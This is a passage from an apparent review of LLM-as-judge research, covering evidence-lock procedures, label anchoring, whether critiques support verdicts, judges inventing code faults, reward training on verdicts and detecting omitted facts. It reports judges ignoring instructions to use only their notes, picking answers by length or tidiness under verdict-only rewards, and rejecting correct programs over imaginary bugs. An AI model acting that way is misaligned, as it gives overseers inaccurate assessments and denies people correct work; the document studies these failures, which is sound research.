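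The hospital's name can also still affect the score through the notes. In the invented example where the name raised a score from 5 to 9, 3 of the 4 added points came through the critique. If the judge can see the name while it writes its notes, a lock removes only the remaining point.

### Labels on near-identical summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a lock called Proof-Before-Preference on five open judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so they differed little in quality. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. When Tapwal and colleagues instead paired a language model's summary with one that older software had extracted from the document, the judges preferred the language model's at least 97% of the time, so labels could have little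 effect on their choices.

The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program. Tapwal and colleagues showed them in their "true" arrangement, flipped them, replaced them with official-looking badges that carried no information (placebo labels), or left them out. In a further test, the judge gave a verdict under flipped labels and then saw the true ones. These are the percentages of verdicts that changed after the reveal:

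| Judge | Baseline | Structured chain of thought | Evidence lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

The baseline judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The structured version named the same four criteria as the lock. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary or made it sound more confident, verdicts and explanations again changed least under the lock.

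These differences are large, but their cause is less clear. The structured judge was supposed to reason through the criteria before deciding, yet its printed template puts the verdict before the explanation. That leaves the lock as the only procedure that definitely put notes before the verdict, so its advantage could come entirely from writing the notes first, not from freezing them.

Ties also make the results harder to interpret. Under the lock, the judges called a tie on 82% to 94% of pairs, regardless of the labels. The baseline judges never did. Tapwal and colleagues describe them as forced to pick a side, although the baseline template lists a tie as an option. The locked judges were probably right, since the human checkers also saw mostly ties. But a judge that constantly calls ties can seem unaffected by labels, or by the order of the answers, even when it isn't.

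The structured judges' results are some evidence that the lock did more than encourage ties. These judges could also call ties, and did so on 71% to 84% of pairs without labels. With labels, their tie rate fell to between 7% and 24%, while the rate under the lock hardly changed.

### Did the judges follow the labels?

Tapwal and colleagues measure the pull of a label as

movement toward the verdict the label favours ÷ all movement toward any verdict,

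where movement means the increase in a verdict's share compared with the test without labels. They treat the true labels as favouring summary 1 and the flipped labels as favouring summary 2. The baseline judges scored 1.00 with true labels, which Tapwal and colleagues read as maximal anchoring, and about 0 with flipped ones. The underlying counts suggest something else. This is how many times in 1,000 pairs each baseline judge chose summary 1:

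| Judge | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

None of the five judges switched to summary 2 when the labels were flipped, as a judge that followed the labels would have. Flipping the labels reduced the share of verdicts for summary 1 by 20 percentage points with Gemma and 10 with Llama, and did not reduce it with the other three. Yet all five chose summary 1 far more often with either arrangement of labels than with none. A judge that leans toward summary 1 whenever it sees labels would score 1.00 and 0 on the measure, as these did. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but mostly not by indicating which summary to prefer.

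The measure can also exaggerate very small changes. Under the lock with true labels, shifts of only 1.0 percentage points toward summary 1 and 0.3 toward summary 2 gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 0.77, which looks like strong anchoring.

The counts also make the reveal test hard to interpret. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs with flipped labels, and again in all 1,000 with true labels. If the reveal had the same effect as showing true labels from the start, their verdicts should have stayed the same, but they changed 76% and 82% of them. Perhaps a judge told that its information was wrong treats its answer as wrong too. A control that repeated the question with the same labels would have shown how much of the 76% to 85% change rate came from asking twice.

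A new label can't change scores that rest only on frozen notes, yet Gemma revised 22% of its verdicts under the lock. Only 77 of its 1,000 verdicts with flipped labels were not ties, so if the reveal test used the same pairs, at least 143 of the roughly 220 revisions must have turned a tie into a preference. The lock probably depended on the judge obeying an instruction to use only the notes, because the printed prompt also contains the document, the summaries and the labels. The labels were also visible while the judge wrote its notes, unlike the suspect's fingerprint in the forensic procedure.

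Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs, sampling error should be only 2 or 3 percentage points, and the smallest gap between the baseline and the lock is 63 points. Prompt wording could have affected the results more than sampling error, but they tested only one wording of each procedure.

Most of this evidence concerns verdicts, but Tapwal and colleagues also found that explanations changed considerably when labels appeared, even where the verdict stayed the same. Some of Mistral's and Llama's explanations shifted toward the language of the labels. The researchers report these results by model and label type, not by procedure, so the label tests don't show that the lock made explanations more faithful.

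### When the notes replace the answers

A much stricter lock made judges worse. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as judges, both with reasoning on. They compared pairs of answers from three datasets with known human preferences: HelpSteer3 (responses in a conversation), FeedbackQA (passages that answer a question) and CoVal (responses that many people had ranked). Each judge made 500 comparisons from each dataset, in both answer orders and under four procedures, for 24,000 judgments in total.

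In standard judging, the model saw the question and both answers, wrote an analysis and gave a verdict, all in one call. Structured judging was the same, except that the model had to list criteria and exact evidence from each answer before comparing them. The evidence lock used two calls. In the first, the model listed strengths, errors and evidence without saying which answer was better. In the second, it saw only that record, without the question or the answers, and chose A, B or a tie. In the pointwise lock, the model assessed each answer in a separate call, then compared the assessments in a third.

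| | Standard | Structured | Evidence lock | Pointwise lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: agreement with people | 75.3% | 76.0% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5: agreement with people | 75.8% | 75.6% | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: verdict changed with order | 10.9% | 9.4% | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5: verdict changed with order | 8.3% | 7.8% | 15.9% | 12.7% |

(The order figures for structured and pointwise judging follow from the differences that Singh reports, so they may be off by a tenth of a point.)

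Structured judging, which asks for evidence within one call, made no clear difference to agreement. Compared with structured judging, the evidence lock lowered agreement by 4.3 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). It raised order inconsistency by 9.5 points for Claude (7.4 to 11.7) and 8.0 for GPT-5 (5.8 to 10.2). Agreement was also 2.4 to 7.2 points lower under the lock than under standard judging, for both models on every dataset. Claude wrote an average of 4,183 tokens per judgment under the lock, compared with 1,864 for structured judging and 1,279 for standard judging.

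Singh suggests that the record leaves out distinctions, compresses trade-offs or keeps a framing that depends on the order of the answers, and that the final call can't repair any of this. A separate check supports the idea that the record loses information. Another model compared Claude's explanations with the reasons people had given for their preferences. The explanations included the criterion that had decided people's preferences in 73.4% of cases under standard judging and 72.1% under structured judging, but only 65.2% under the evidence lock and 62.1% under the pointwise lock. Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons also rose from 2.6% under standard judging to 4.3% under the evidence lock. Because a model assigned these labels, they are weaker evidence than the agreement figures.

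The lock added a call, forbade comparison while the judge collected evidence, froze the record and removed the original texts. Singh acknowledges that the experiment can't show which of these changes made the results worse. A version in which the second call received both the record and the answers would have helped isolate the effect of removing the texts.

Some of the rise in order inconsistency may also be due to chance. Neither model was set to give fixed outputs, so two runs could differ even with the answers in the same order, and a procedure with more calls has more opportunities to vary. Singh reports no repeat runs with the order unchanged.

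### How both results can hold

A judge whose notes on the two migraine summaries never mention the liver injuries might call a tie, whichever summary carries the famous hospital's name. It would have resisted the cue by Tapwal and colleagues' measures but made a mistake by Singh's, because people prefer the fuller summary and a tie never counts as agreement.

This may have happened in Singh's experiment. Singh doesn't report how often the judges called ties, but if the lock made ties more common, as it did for the small models, agreement would fall automatically. An increase of 6 or 7 percentage points would account for the whole loss if those pairs were otherwise typical. Order inconsistency could also rise, since a tie in one order and a preference in the other count as a change. Some of those ties might be reasonable for close pairs, but the lower recall of people's decisive criteria suggests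 the records also lost useful information.

The models also differed. The small open models had large, erratic shifts that a lock could suppress. A lock had less room to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which could reason before they answered and, under standard judging, changed their verdicts on only about a tenth of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Singh also attached no misleading labels, so the experiment doesn't test the benefit that Tapwal and colleagues were looking for. A lock might have made these stronger judges less sensitive to labels but also less accurate.

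The most important difference is probably whether the judge can still see the source material when it decides. Tapwal and colleagues' judges apparently still had access to the document and summaries and were only instructed not to use them. Gemma's revisions suggest that judges can use the material despite such instructions. Singh's final call had no access to the answers, which rules this out but also means the judge can't recover anything the notes missed.

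### Keeping the source in view

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it can't see the source. It used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against documents, and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Their scores were close in both conditions, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

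In one of their examples, from another dataset, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge could also see the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that scores from frozen notes has at least part of the source, but it would also miss this error if the notes left out the price.

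A short record can be enough if it contains the right material. Kumar and colleagues found that keeping only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. But they chose the passages closest to the claims under review. For the migraine summary, that method would select the passages about efficacy and miss the sentence about liver injury, because nothing in the summary resembles it. Their result supports using short records to check what a text says, but probably not to find what it leaves out.

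A prompt can also require quotations without hiding anything from the judge. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and made the judge cite one for each complaint, the average number of false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, freeze the judge's checklist instead of its notes. The judge reads the text, decides how far it meets each item on the checklist and cites evidence, and a program checks the citations where it can. To see what the evidence step contributes, they removed it and measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, agreement fell from 0.708 to 0.683 on student essays, from 0.398 to 0.374 on summaries, from 0.529 to 0.509 on essays by learners of English, and from 0.614 to 0.561 on texts generated from structured data.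 The error ranges overlap in every case, so the benefit is uncertain, but all four differences favor keeping the evidence step, and it caused no loss like the one under Singh's lock.

A small comparison in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from recording evidence first. A judge compared 30 pairs of stories, with each pair shown in both orders. In one version the judge only stated a preference, and in the other it first recorded a judgment on each component, such as whether the story included a required phrase. On how well the stories followed their instructions, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 76.7% of pairs in the simple version and 70.0% in the evidence-first version. On creative quality, the figures were 83.3% and 80.0%. These differences, of two pairs and one pair,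 are far too small to show that either version is better.

The component judgments weren't fully stable either. Of 496 decisions about whether a story met a particular requirement, 66 changed when the order changed, or about two for every pair of stories. A judge that records its evidence first can still record different evidence the next time, and a lock would only preserve whichever version it produced.

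In the lock study, Singh recommends letting the final judge see both the record and the original answers, and allowing corrections to an incomplete record. This would be closer to the forensic procedure, especially if the judge wrote its notes before seeing any labels and the system logged every later change. Neither lock study tested this combination. A fair test would need pairs in which one text really is better, because a judge comparing near-identical summaries can resist every label without noticing anything about the texts.

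## Does the verdict follow from the critique, and for the right reasons?

Making a judge commit to its evidence first does little good if it then weighs that evidence badly. A judge might note that the migraine summary leaves out eleven cases of serious liver injury and still give it 8 out of 10. Another might rightly fail the summary but for a false reason, claiming that it misstates the length of the trial when it doesn't. A third, told to list the faults in the fuller summary, might complain that it omits one-year results, although the trial lasted only twelve weeks.

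Comparing these verdicts with an expert's would reveal the error in the 8 out of 10, but not the false complaint about the trial's length, because the judge that made it still reached the correct verdict.

### Serious faults, small deductions

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in real mathematics exams. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme, analysed the student's steps, and then gave a score. The score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 26.3% of solutions for Qwen 3.5 Plus, 28.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 41.1% for GPT-5.2 and 48.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When a second person graded 50 of the solutions, no score differed from the first expert's by that much.

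In one solution, a student simplified a trigonometric expression to twice its correct value. Gemini labeled this a "Major Error" but then gave the solution 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. In another, a student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before treating the whole sequence as geometric, and later added up a series incorrectly. Gemini identified both faults but took off only one point for the missing proof and three for the sum. Its total was 10 out of 14, and the expert's was 5.

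These scores don't really contradict the critiques. According to its explanations, Gemini gave credit for later steps that followed correctly from the earlier mistake, as many teachers do, but the marking scheme was stricter. Mao and colleagues conclude that in these cases the judge's scoring policy was more at fault than its ability to find errors. If so, a more thorough critique wouldn't help much. When they told Gemini to verify the solution before scoring, the share of scores at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

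We can't tell how often this happens. Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 solutions on which Gemini was at least two points off, and 26 were disagreements about how severely to penalise an error. But Gemini may not have named the error in all 26, and the researchers classified the sequence example, where it did name the faults, under logical rigour instead.

### Explanations that contradict the verdict

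Zhang and colleagues checked directly whether critiques supported verdicts. Their judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. The open model GPT-OSS-120B then audited each judgment by reading the answer, criterion, critique and verdict. It marked the critique as inconsistent if it contradicted the verdict, failed to justify it, or was too vague to support it. Zhang and colleagues ran the audit in eight settings, one for each combination of two judges, two models that wrote the answers, and the two subjects.

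In seven of the eight settings, true-or-false verdicts were more consistent with their critiques than 0-to-10 ratings were. This is unsurprising, since a critique that names one missing detail clearly supports "false" but could fit a 4 or a 7. Assessing every criterion in a single call also made the smaller judge much less consistent.

Verdict-first judges were more consistent than critique-first judges, again in seven of eight settings. We would expect this if judges rationalize, because a judge that has already given its verdict can write a critique to match. A high consistency rate therefore shows that the critique and the verdict agree, but not that the critique produced the verdict or that the critique is complete. For example, a judge that praises the migraine summary and passes it is perfectly consistent, even if its critique misses a problem.

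The verdict-first judges were also the most accurate in five of the eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Models trained on their verdicts had the best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. But the verdict-first judges were more lenient than critique-first judges, so they recognised more of the criteria that an answer met and missed more of those it failed. If a criterion required an answer to mention a side effect, they would be more likely to pass an answer that omitted it.

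*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often judges contradict themselves. Jin and Chen asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. Half of the more than 1,400 programs were correct, and half had a known bug. Two of the prompts asked for an explanation after the verdict, and GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation supported the verdict.

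Across those two prompts, GPT-4o's own explanations were contradictory or unclear in 63 cases, or about 2% of its verdicts. The figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 313, or about 11%. (One of the prompts required an explanation only when the model rejected the code, so the rate among actual explanations may be higher.)

The two models also contradicted themselves in opposite directions. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected the code and then described it as fine. In 88% of Gemini's, it accepted the code and then described a defect. A program that reads only the verdict would miss the defects Gemini described.

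### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Checking whether a judge has noticed the right fault is easier when the fault is known in advance. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to questions in fields such as medicine, law and science, and had GPT-4o write a second version of each with one planted error: a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges compared the two versions, wrote a short rationale, and then named the better one.

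Li and colleagues took 100 correct verdicts from each judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check whether the rationale identified the planted error. A rationale failed if it gave only a vague preference or complained about something else. Of the 700 rationales, 622 (89%) passed.

A person then reviewed all 78 failures and 42 of the passes. The reviewer disagreed with Claude on ten of the failures, each time because the rationale had found the error, and on none of the passes. That leaves 68 correct verdicts, just under 10%, with a wrong or vague reason. The reviewer could see Claude's labels, though, which makes agreement more likely. Six of the ten disagreements concerned missing qualifications, perhaps because it is hard to judge whether a rationale has described an omission precisely enough.

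Most of these pairs were easy, and most judges were right over 90% of the time on most types of error. On 245 harder pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong, the share of correct verdicts with the right reason ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini runs from 11% to 78%, so we can't use these figures to rank the judges.

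This measure also excludes wrong verdicts. On the harder pairs, GPT-4o-mini gave the right reason for 75% of its correct verdicts, but only about 27% of its verdicts were correct. It therefore got both the verdict and the reason right about 20% of the time (0.27 × 0.75). Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right 77% of the time.

Models that review code appear to do worse. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation described the symptom, such as an incorrect output, at least 94% of the time, but matched the type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

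But the types are coarse, and at least one published mismatch looks like a sound diagnosis. In that example, a function that should count the digits of a number stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The explanation quoted that condition and included a sufficient fix, which was to continue the loop to 0. It still counted as a mismatch because it described the problem as missing logic, while the label was "value misuse". The true share of wrong reasons is probably lower than these figures.

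A judge can also reach the same verdict for different reasons each time. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), judges that checked whether texts followed instructions repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time, but their reasoning varied far more. The different reasons could all have been true, and one verdict was so common that high agreement was almost guaranteed.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

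Ordinary texts have no planted error to look for. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a judge's reasons with the reasons people gave for their preferences, a measure called Rationale Consistency.

The study used HelpSteer3, whose human preferences come with written explanations. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and the study kept comparisons that had three to seven points. The judge listed five reasons in order of importance and then gave its verdict. Another model compared each of the judge's reasons with each point in the human explanation and scored each match from 0 (absent, contradicted or too generic) to 1 (a full match).

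A program then pairs up the reasons so that the total match score is as high as possible. Each reason can appear in only one pair. For a single comparison,

consistency = highest total match score ÷ number of human reasons,

and a judge's overall score is the average across all comparisons.

Suppose that a person prefers the fuller migraine summary for three reasons, and that a judge gives three reasons of its own (the match scores are invented):

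| Judge's reason | Human: original omits the liver injuries | Human: original doesn't say how many took the drug | Human: fuller version is still brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original mentions neither the liver injuries nor the number of patients on the drug | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The fuller version reads quickly | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The fuller version sounds more professional | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge's opening reason fully matches two human reasons but can pair with only one. The highest total is therefore 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the consistency is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5. If the opening reason could pair with both, the consistency would be 2.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83. The rule stops one broad remark from earning credit for several points, but it also penalises a judge that puts two good points in the same sentence, as this one did.

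The score weights every human reason equally, so it doesn't reflect how serious an omission is. A judge whose critique included the number of patients and the brevity, but not the liver injuries, would score 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, which is higher than the score of the judge whose critique included the injuries.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best matched only about 40% of the human reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower.

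In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, using the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. Both o3 and o3-mini correctly chose response B. The human reviewer noted that A used hashtags, went over the limit and never named the product, and that B left out playing in advance. o3 found both omissions and the excess length, scoring 3 out of 4. o3-mini scored 0. It praised B's emoji and clear labels, and credited B for describing the advertisements in a heading as under 100 characters, without checking that they were.

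Wang and colleagues describe correct verdicts with poor reasons as "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its real goals. In this example, o3-mini seems to have relied on superficial features and stated this in its output, and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything.

A consistency of 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely two people's reasons would match. Human reviewers may overlook faults too, and the judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the reviewer didn't mention.

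### Faults that aren't there

CriticGPT invented some of the bugs it reported, and ordinary models do the same when someone prompts them to review code. Jin and Chen tested how the prompt affects this. The simplest prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. Another asked for the verdict and then a brief explanation. The fullest asked for the verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. These are the percentages of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks:

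| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

On MBPP, a larger set of simple tasks, GPT-4o's rejections of correct programs rose from 35.9% to 74.1% and then 87.9%.

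Not all of these differences are reliable. When Jin and Chen ran the fullest prompt again for a later experiment, Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 36.0%, and Gemini rejected 25.0% instead of 34.1%. On the second run, Gemini was no stricter than with the simplest prompt. The increases for GPT-4o (70.7% on the second run) and Llama (82.3%) are much too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

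All three prompts put the verdict first, so the request itself must have made the models stricter, as it may have in Chen and colleagues' dialogue experiment. A prompt that asks for a correction may imply that something needs correcting. These results don't show what happens when a judge writes its critique first, although a judge that has listed imaginary faults would presumably be even less likely to accept the code.

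The stricter verdicts did catch a few more bugs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly accepted four buggy programs with the simplest prompt and none with the fullest, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose by 77, from 43 to 120. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, that is worthwhile only if missing a bug is at least 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct program.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the judge claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. The judge added a requirement that wasn't in the task in another 14%, reported a non-existent boundary error (such as using "less than" where "less than or equal to" was needed) in 13%, and misread the task in 12%. Adding a requirement is like inventing an omission, because the judge faults the program for lacking something nobody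 asked for.

Some rejections may be defensible, because a short requirement can have more than one reasonable reading and the reference program follows only one. But this ambiguity can't explain why the same model rejected the same programs more often when the prompt changed.

As a remedy, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests. They overruled a rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or made the program worse. This reduced the average rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which correct programs should pass by design, so anyone who had those tests could settle most cases without a judge.

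### What training on verdicts does to critiques

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a judge to write a critique and then a verdict. In the method Wang and colleagues used, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair of responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 if the verdict matches the human preference and 0 if it doesn't.

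Suppose a judge writes four judgments of the two migraine summaries. Three choose the fuller one, but only one mentions the liver injuries, and the other two praise the layout. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so training encourages all three correct judgments equally. If all four had chosen the fuller summary, their rewards would be the same and training would favour none of them, however poor their critiques.

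Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts improves its critiques only when better critiques make correct verdicts more likely. Checking each step of a calculation probably makes a correct verdict more likely. But when people compare two pieces of writing, the one they judge better is often also longer or tidier, so a judge can earn most of the reward by picking the longer or tidier piece.

Wang and colleagues found that critiques got worse under this training. Rationale Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing that different people had reviewed. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judges also wrote more claims that nobody could check.

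They then added a reward for reasons that match people's. For each matching reason in the judge's list, they calculated the share of reasons up to and including that one that matched. They added up these shares and divided by the number of human reasons. If there are three human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the result is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 3 = 0.56. If its first and second match, it is (1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67, so the result is higher when matching reasons come earlier. They multiplied this result by the reward for the verdict, so a judge with a wrong verdict receives no reward.

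With the combined reward, consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Compared with training on verdicts alone, the combined reward also raised the larger judge's verdict accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. By contrast, Shao and colleagues' penalty for invented faults had improved critiques but not scores. The combined method learned from people's reasons as well as their choices, and this extra information may account for part of the gain.

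The improvement in critiques carried over only partly to new material. On creative writing, consistency reached 0.25, barely above its level before training but much better than the 0.17 after training on verdicts alone.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning, because nothing in the reward depended on the verdict. The combined reward requires both the reasons and the verdict to be right, but it doesn't test whether the verdict depends on the reasons. A judge could learn to write the reasons people usually give and, separately, to pick the response people usually prefer.

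People's reasons also limit what a judge can learn from this reward. If the people who compared the migraine summaries had overlooked the liver injuries, a judge that mentioned the injuries would have earned nothing for it and received less credit for any matching reason it listed afterwards.

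## Why is a missing fact harder to criticise than a wrong one?

People and judges can both overlook the missing liver injuries because nothing in the original migraine summary refers to them. If the summary had said that the trial lasted twenty weeks, a judge could quote the claim, check it against the report, and find that the trial lasted twelve. To criticise the omission, the judge has to check for liver injuries without any prompt from the summary.

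How hard this is depends on where the missing fact is. The liver injuries are in the trial report, so a judge that has the report can find them by comparing the two texts. If the report also left them out, and only an earlier trial of the same drug had recorded them, the summary would match its source, and the judge would have to know about the earlier trial or look for it. Claude faced this problem with the tutoring pitch in Song and colleagues' study and had to recall China's ban from its own knowledge.

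A judge also has to decide whether an absence matters. Any summary leaves out most of its source, and nobody would fault this one for omitting the clinics' addresses. Most of the experiments below avoid this difficulty because the researchers deleted something that should be there and checked whether a model noticed.

### Finding deleted lines

Spotting omissions should be easiest when the judge has the complete original and everything missing counts as an error. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub pull requests (proposed edits to a software project). A simple program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions.

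They scored the answers by F1, which penalises both missed lines and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × lines correctly named ÷ (lines named + lines actually missing).

Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on had the best average score, 71.2 out of 100. Scores varied widely with the material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also with reasoning on, scored 96.0 on numbers, 72.7 on poems and 40.0 on code changes.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues had three models find lines that someone had added to the copy instead:

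| Model | Lines deleted from poems | Lines deleted from code | Lines added to poems | Lines added to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 35.7 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 31.3 | 99.5 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 29.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |

On average, the models scored 56.9 points lower on deletions than on additions. But the added lines came from Harry Potter material, and the prompt told the models so. A line about Hogwarts is easy to spot in a poem or a piece of code, even without the original. The difference would probably be smaller in a fairer test, where the added lines matched the document's style.

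Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which most language models draw on earlier text. For each token, the model computes a query, compares it with a key for every earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, and so no keys. It still has keys in the original, but the model has to detect that nothing in the copy corresponds to them.

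To test this idea, researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, though less.

These results fit the attention explanation but don't establish it, because the markers show the model where each gap is, which would also help a person proofreading a long poem. Markers can't help a real judge, because it has no information about where the gap is, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

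Reasoning helped only modestly, raising Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, and it added about 8,000 tokens per document. Reasoning models often wrote several times the document's length, perhaps because they were reconstructing it.

The models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing, so they might struggle to spot a single important omission in a summary, though some of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and also names five lines that aren't missing. If 50 lines are missing, its F1 is 84 (2 × 40 ÷ 95). If only 5 are missing, its F1 is 57 (2 × 4 ÷ 14), even though it finds the same share of them.

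All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and there are few newer results. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, has a page titled *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* that lists a May 2026 run scoring 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code changes. The run appears to come from *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing evaluations and uses AI agents to convert published papers into it.

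The page attributes these scores to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the seventies on poems. Either the label is wrong or the rebuilt test was easier. A second run with the same label scored only 23.4 on code changes, so the set-up clearly affects the results. If the scores are roughly right, models can now find deleted lines almost perfectly in poems and number sequences, but not in code.

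Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model judges summaries. A summary rewords its source, so a judge can't match the two line by line, and the judge must still decide which of the missing facts the summary should have included.

### When the judge sees only the shortened text

Some judges have no original to compare with. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, started with 450 worked solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution. Three judges then scored from 0 to 4 how completely the remaining text showed the reasoning, without seeing the deleted steps. For reference scores, GPT-4.1 used the same scale but saw the full solution and the deleted steps. These are the average scores:

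| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges gave lower scores as more steps disappeared, but not by enough. With 70% of the middle steps gone, they still gave a score of about 3 out of 4.

GPT-4.1 produced both the reference scores and one set of judge's scores. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, it gave 2.17 when it was shown what was missing and 2.95 when it wasn't. Part of this difference may come from being shown that steps had been deleted, which would make any reader more critical. The reference scores may also be wrong, because a skilled reader can fill in routine algebra and might reasonably call a solution complete with several steps missing.

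Mittal and Arike also replaced one step in each solution with an illogical one. Given the altered step and everything before it, the judges rejected the step 83% to 95% of the time, but they also rejected 10% to 30% of sound steps.

The judges did much worse when they had to find the wrong step in the whole solution. They picked the exact step only 56% to 68% of the time, and reported an error in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. So wrong statements are hard to find too, unless someone points to them. But a judge can look for them by examining each statement in turn, which doesn't work for a missing fact.

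### Recognising a member and listing them all

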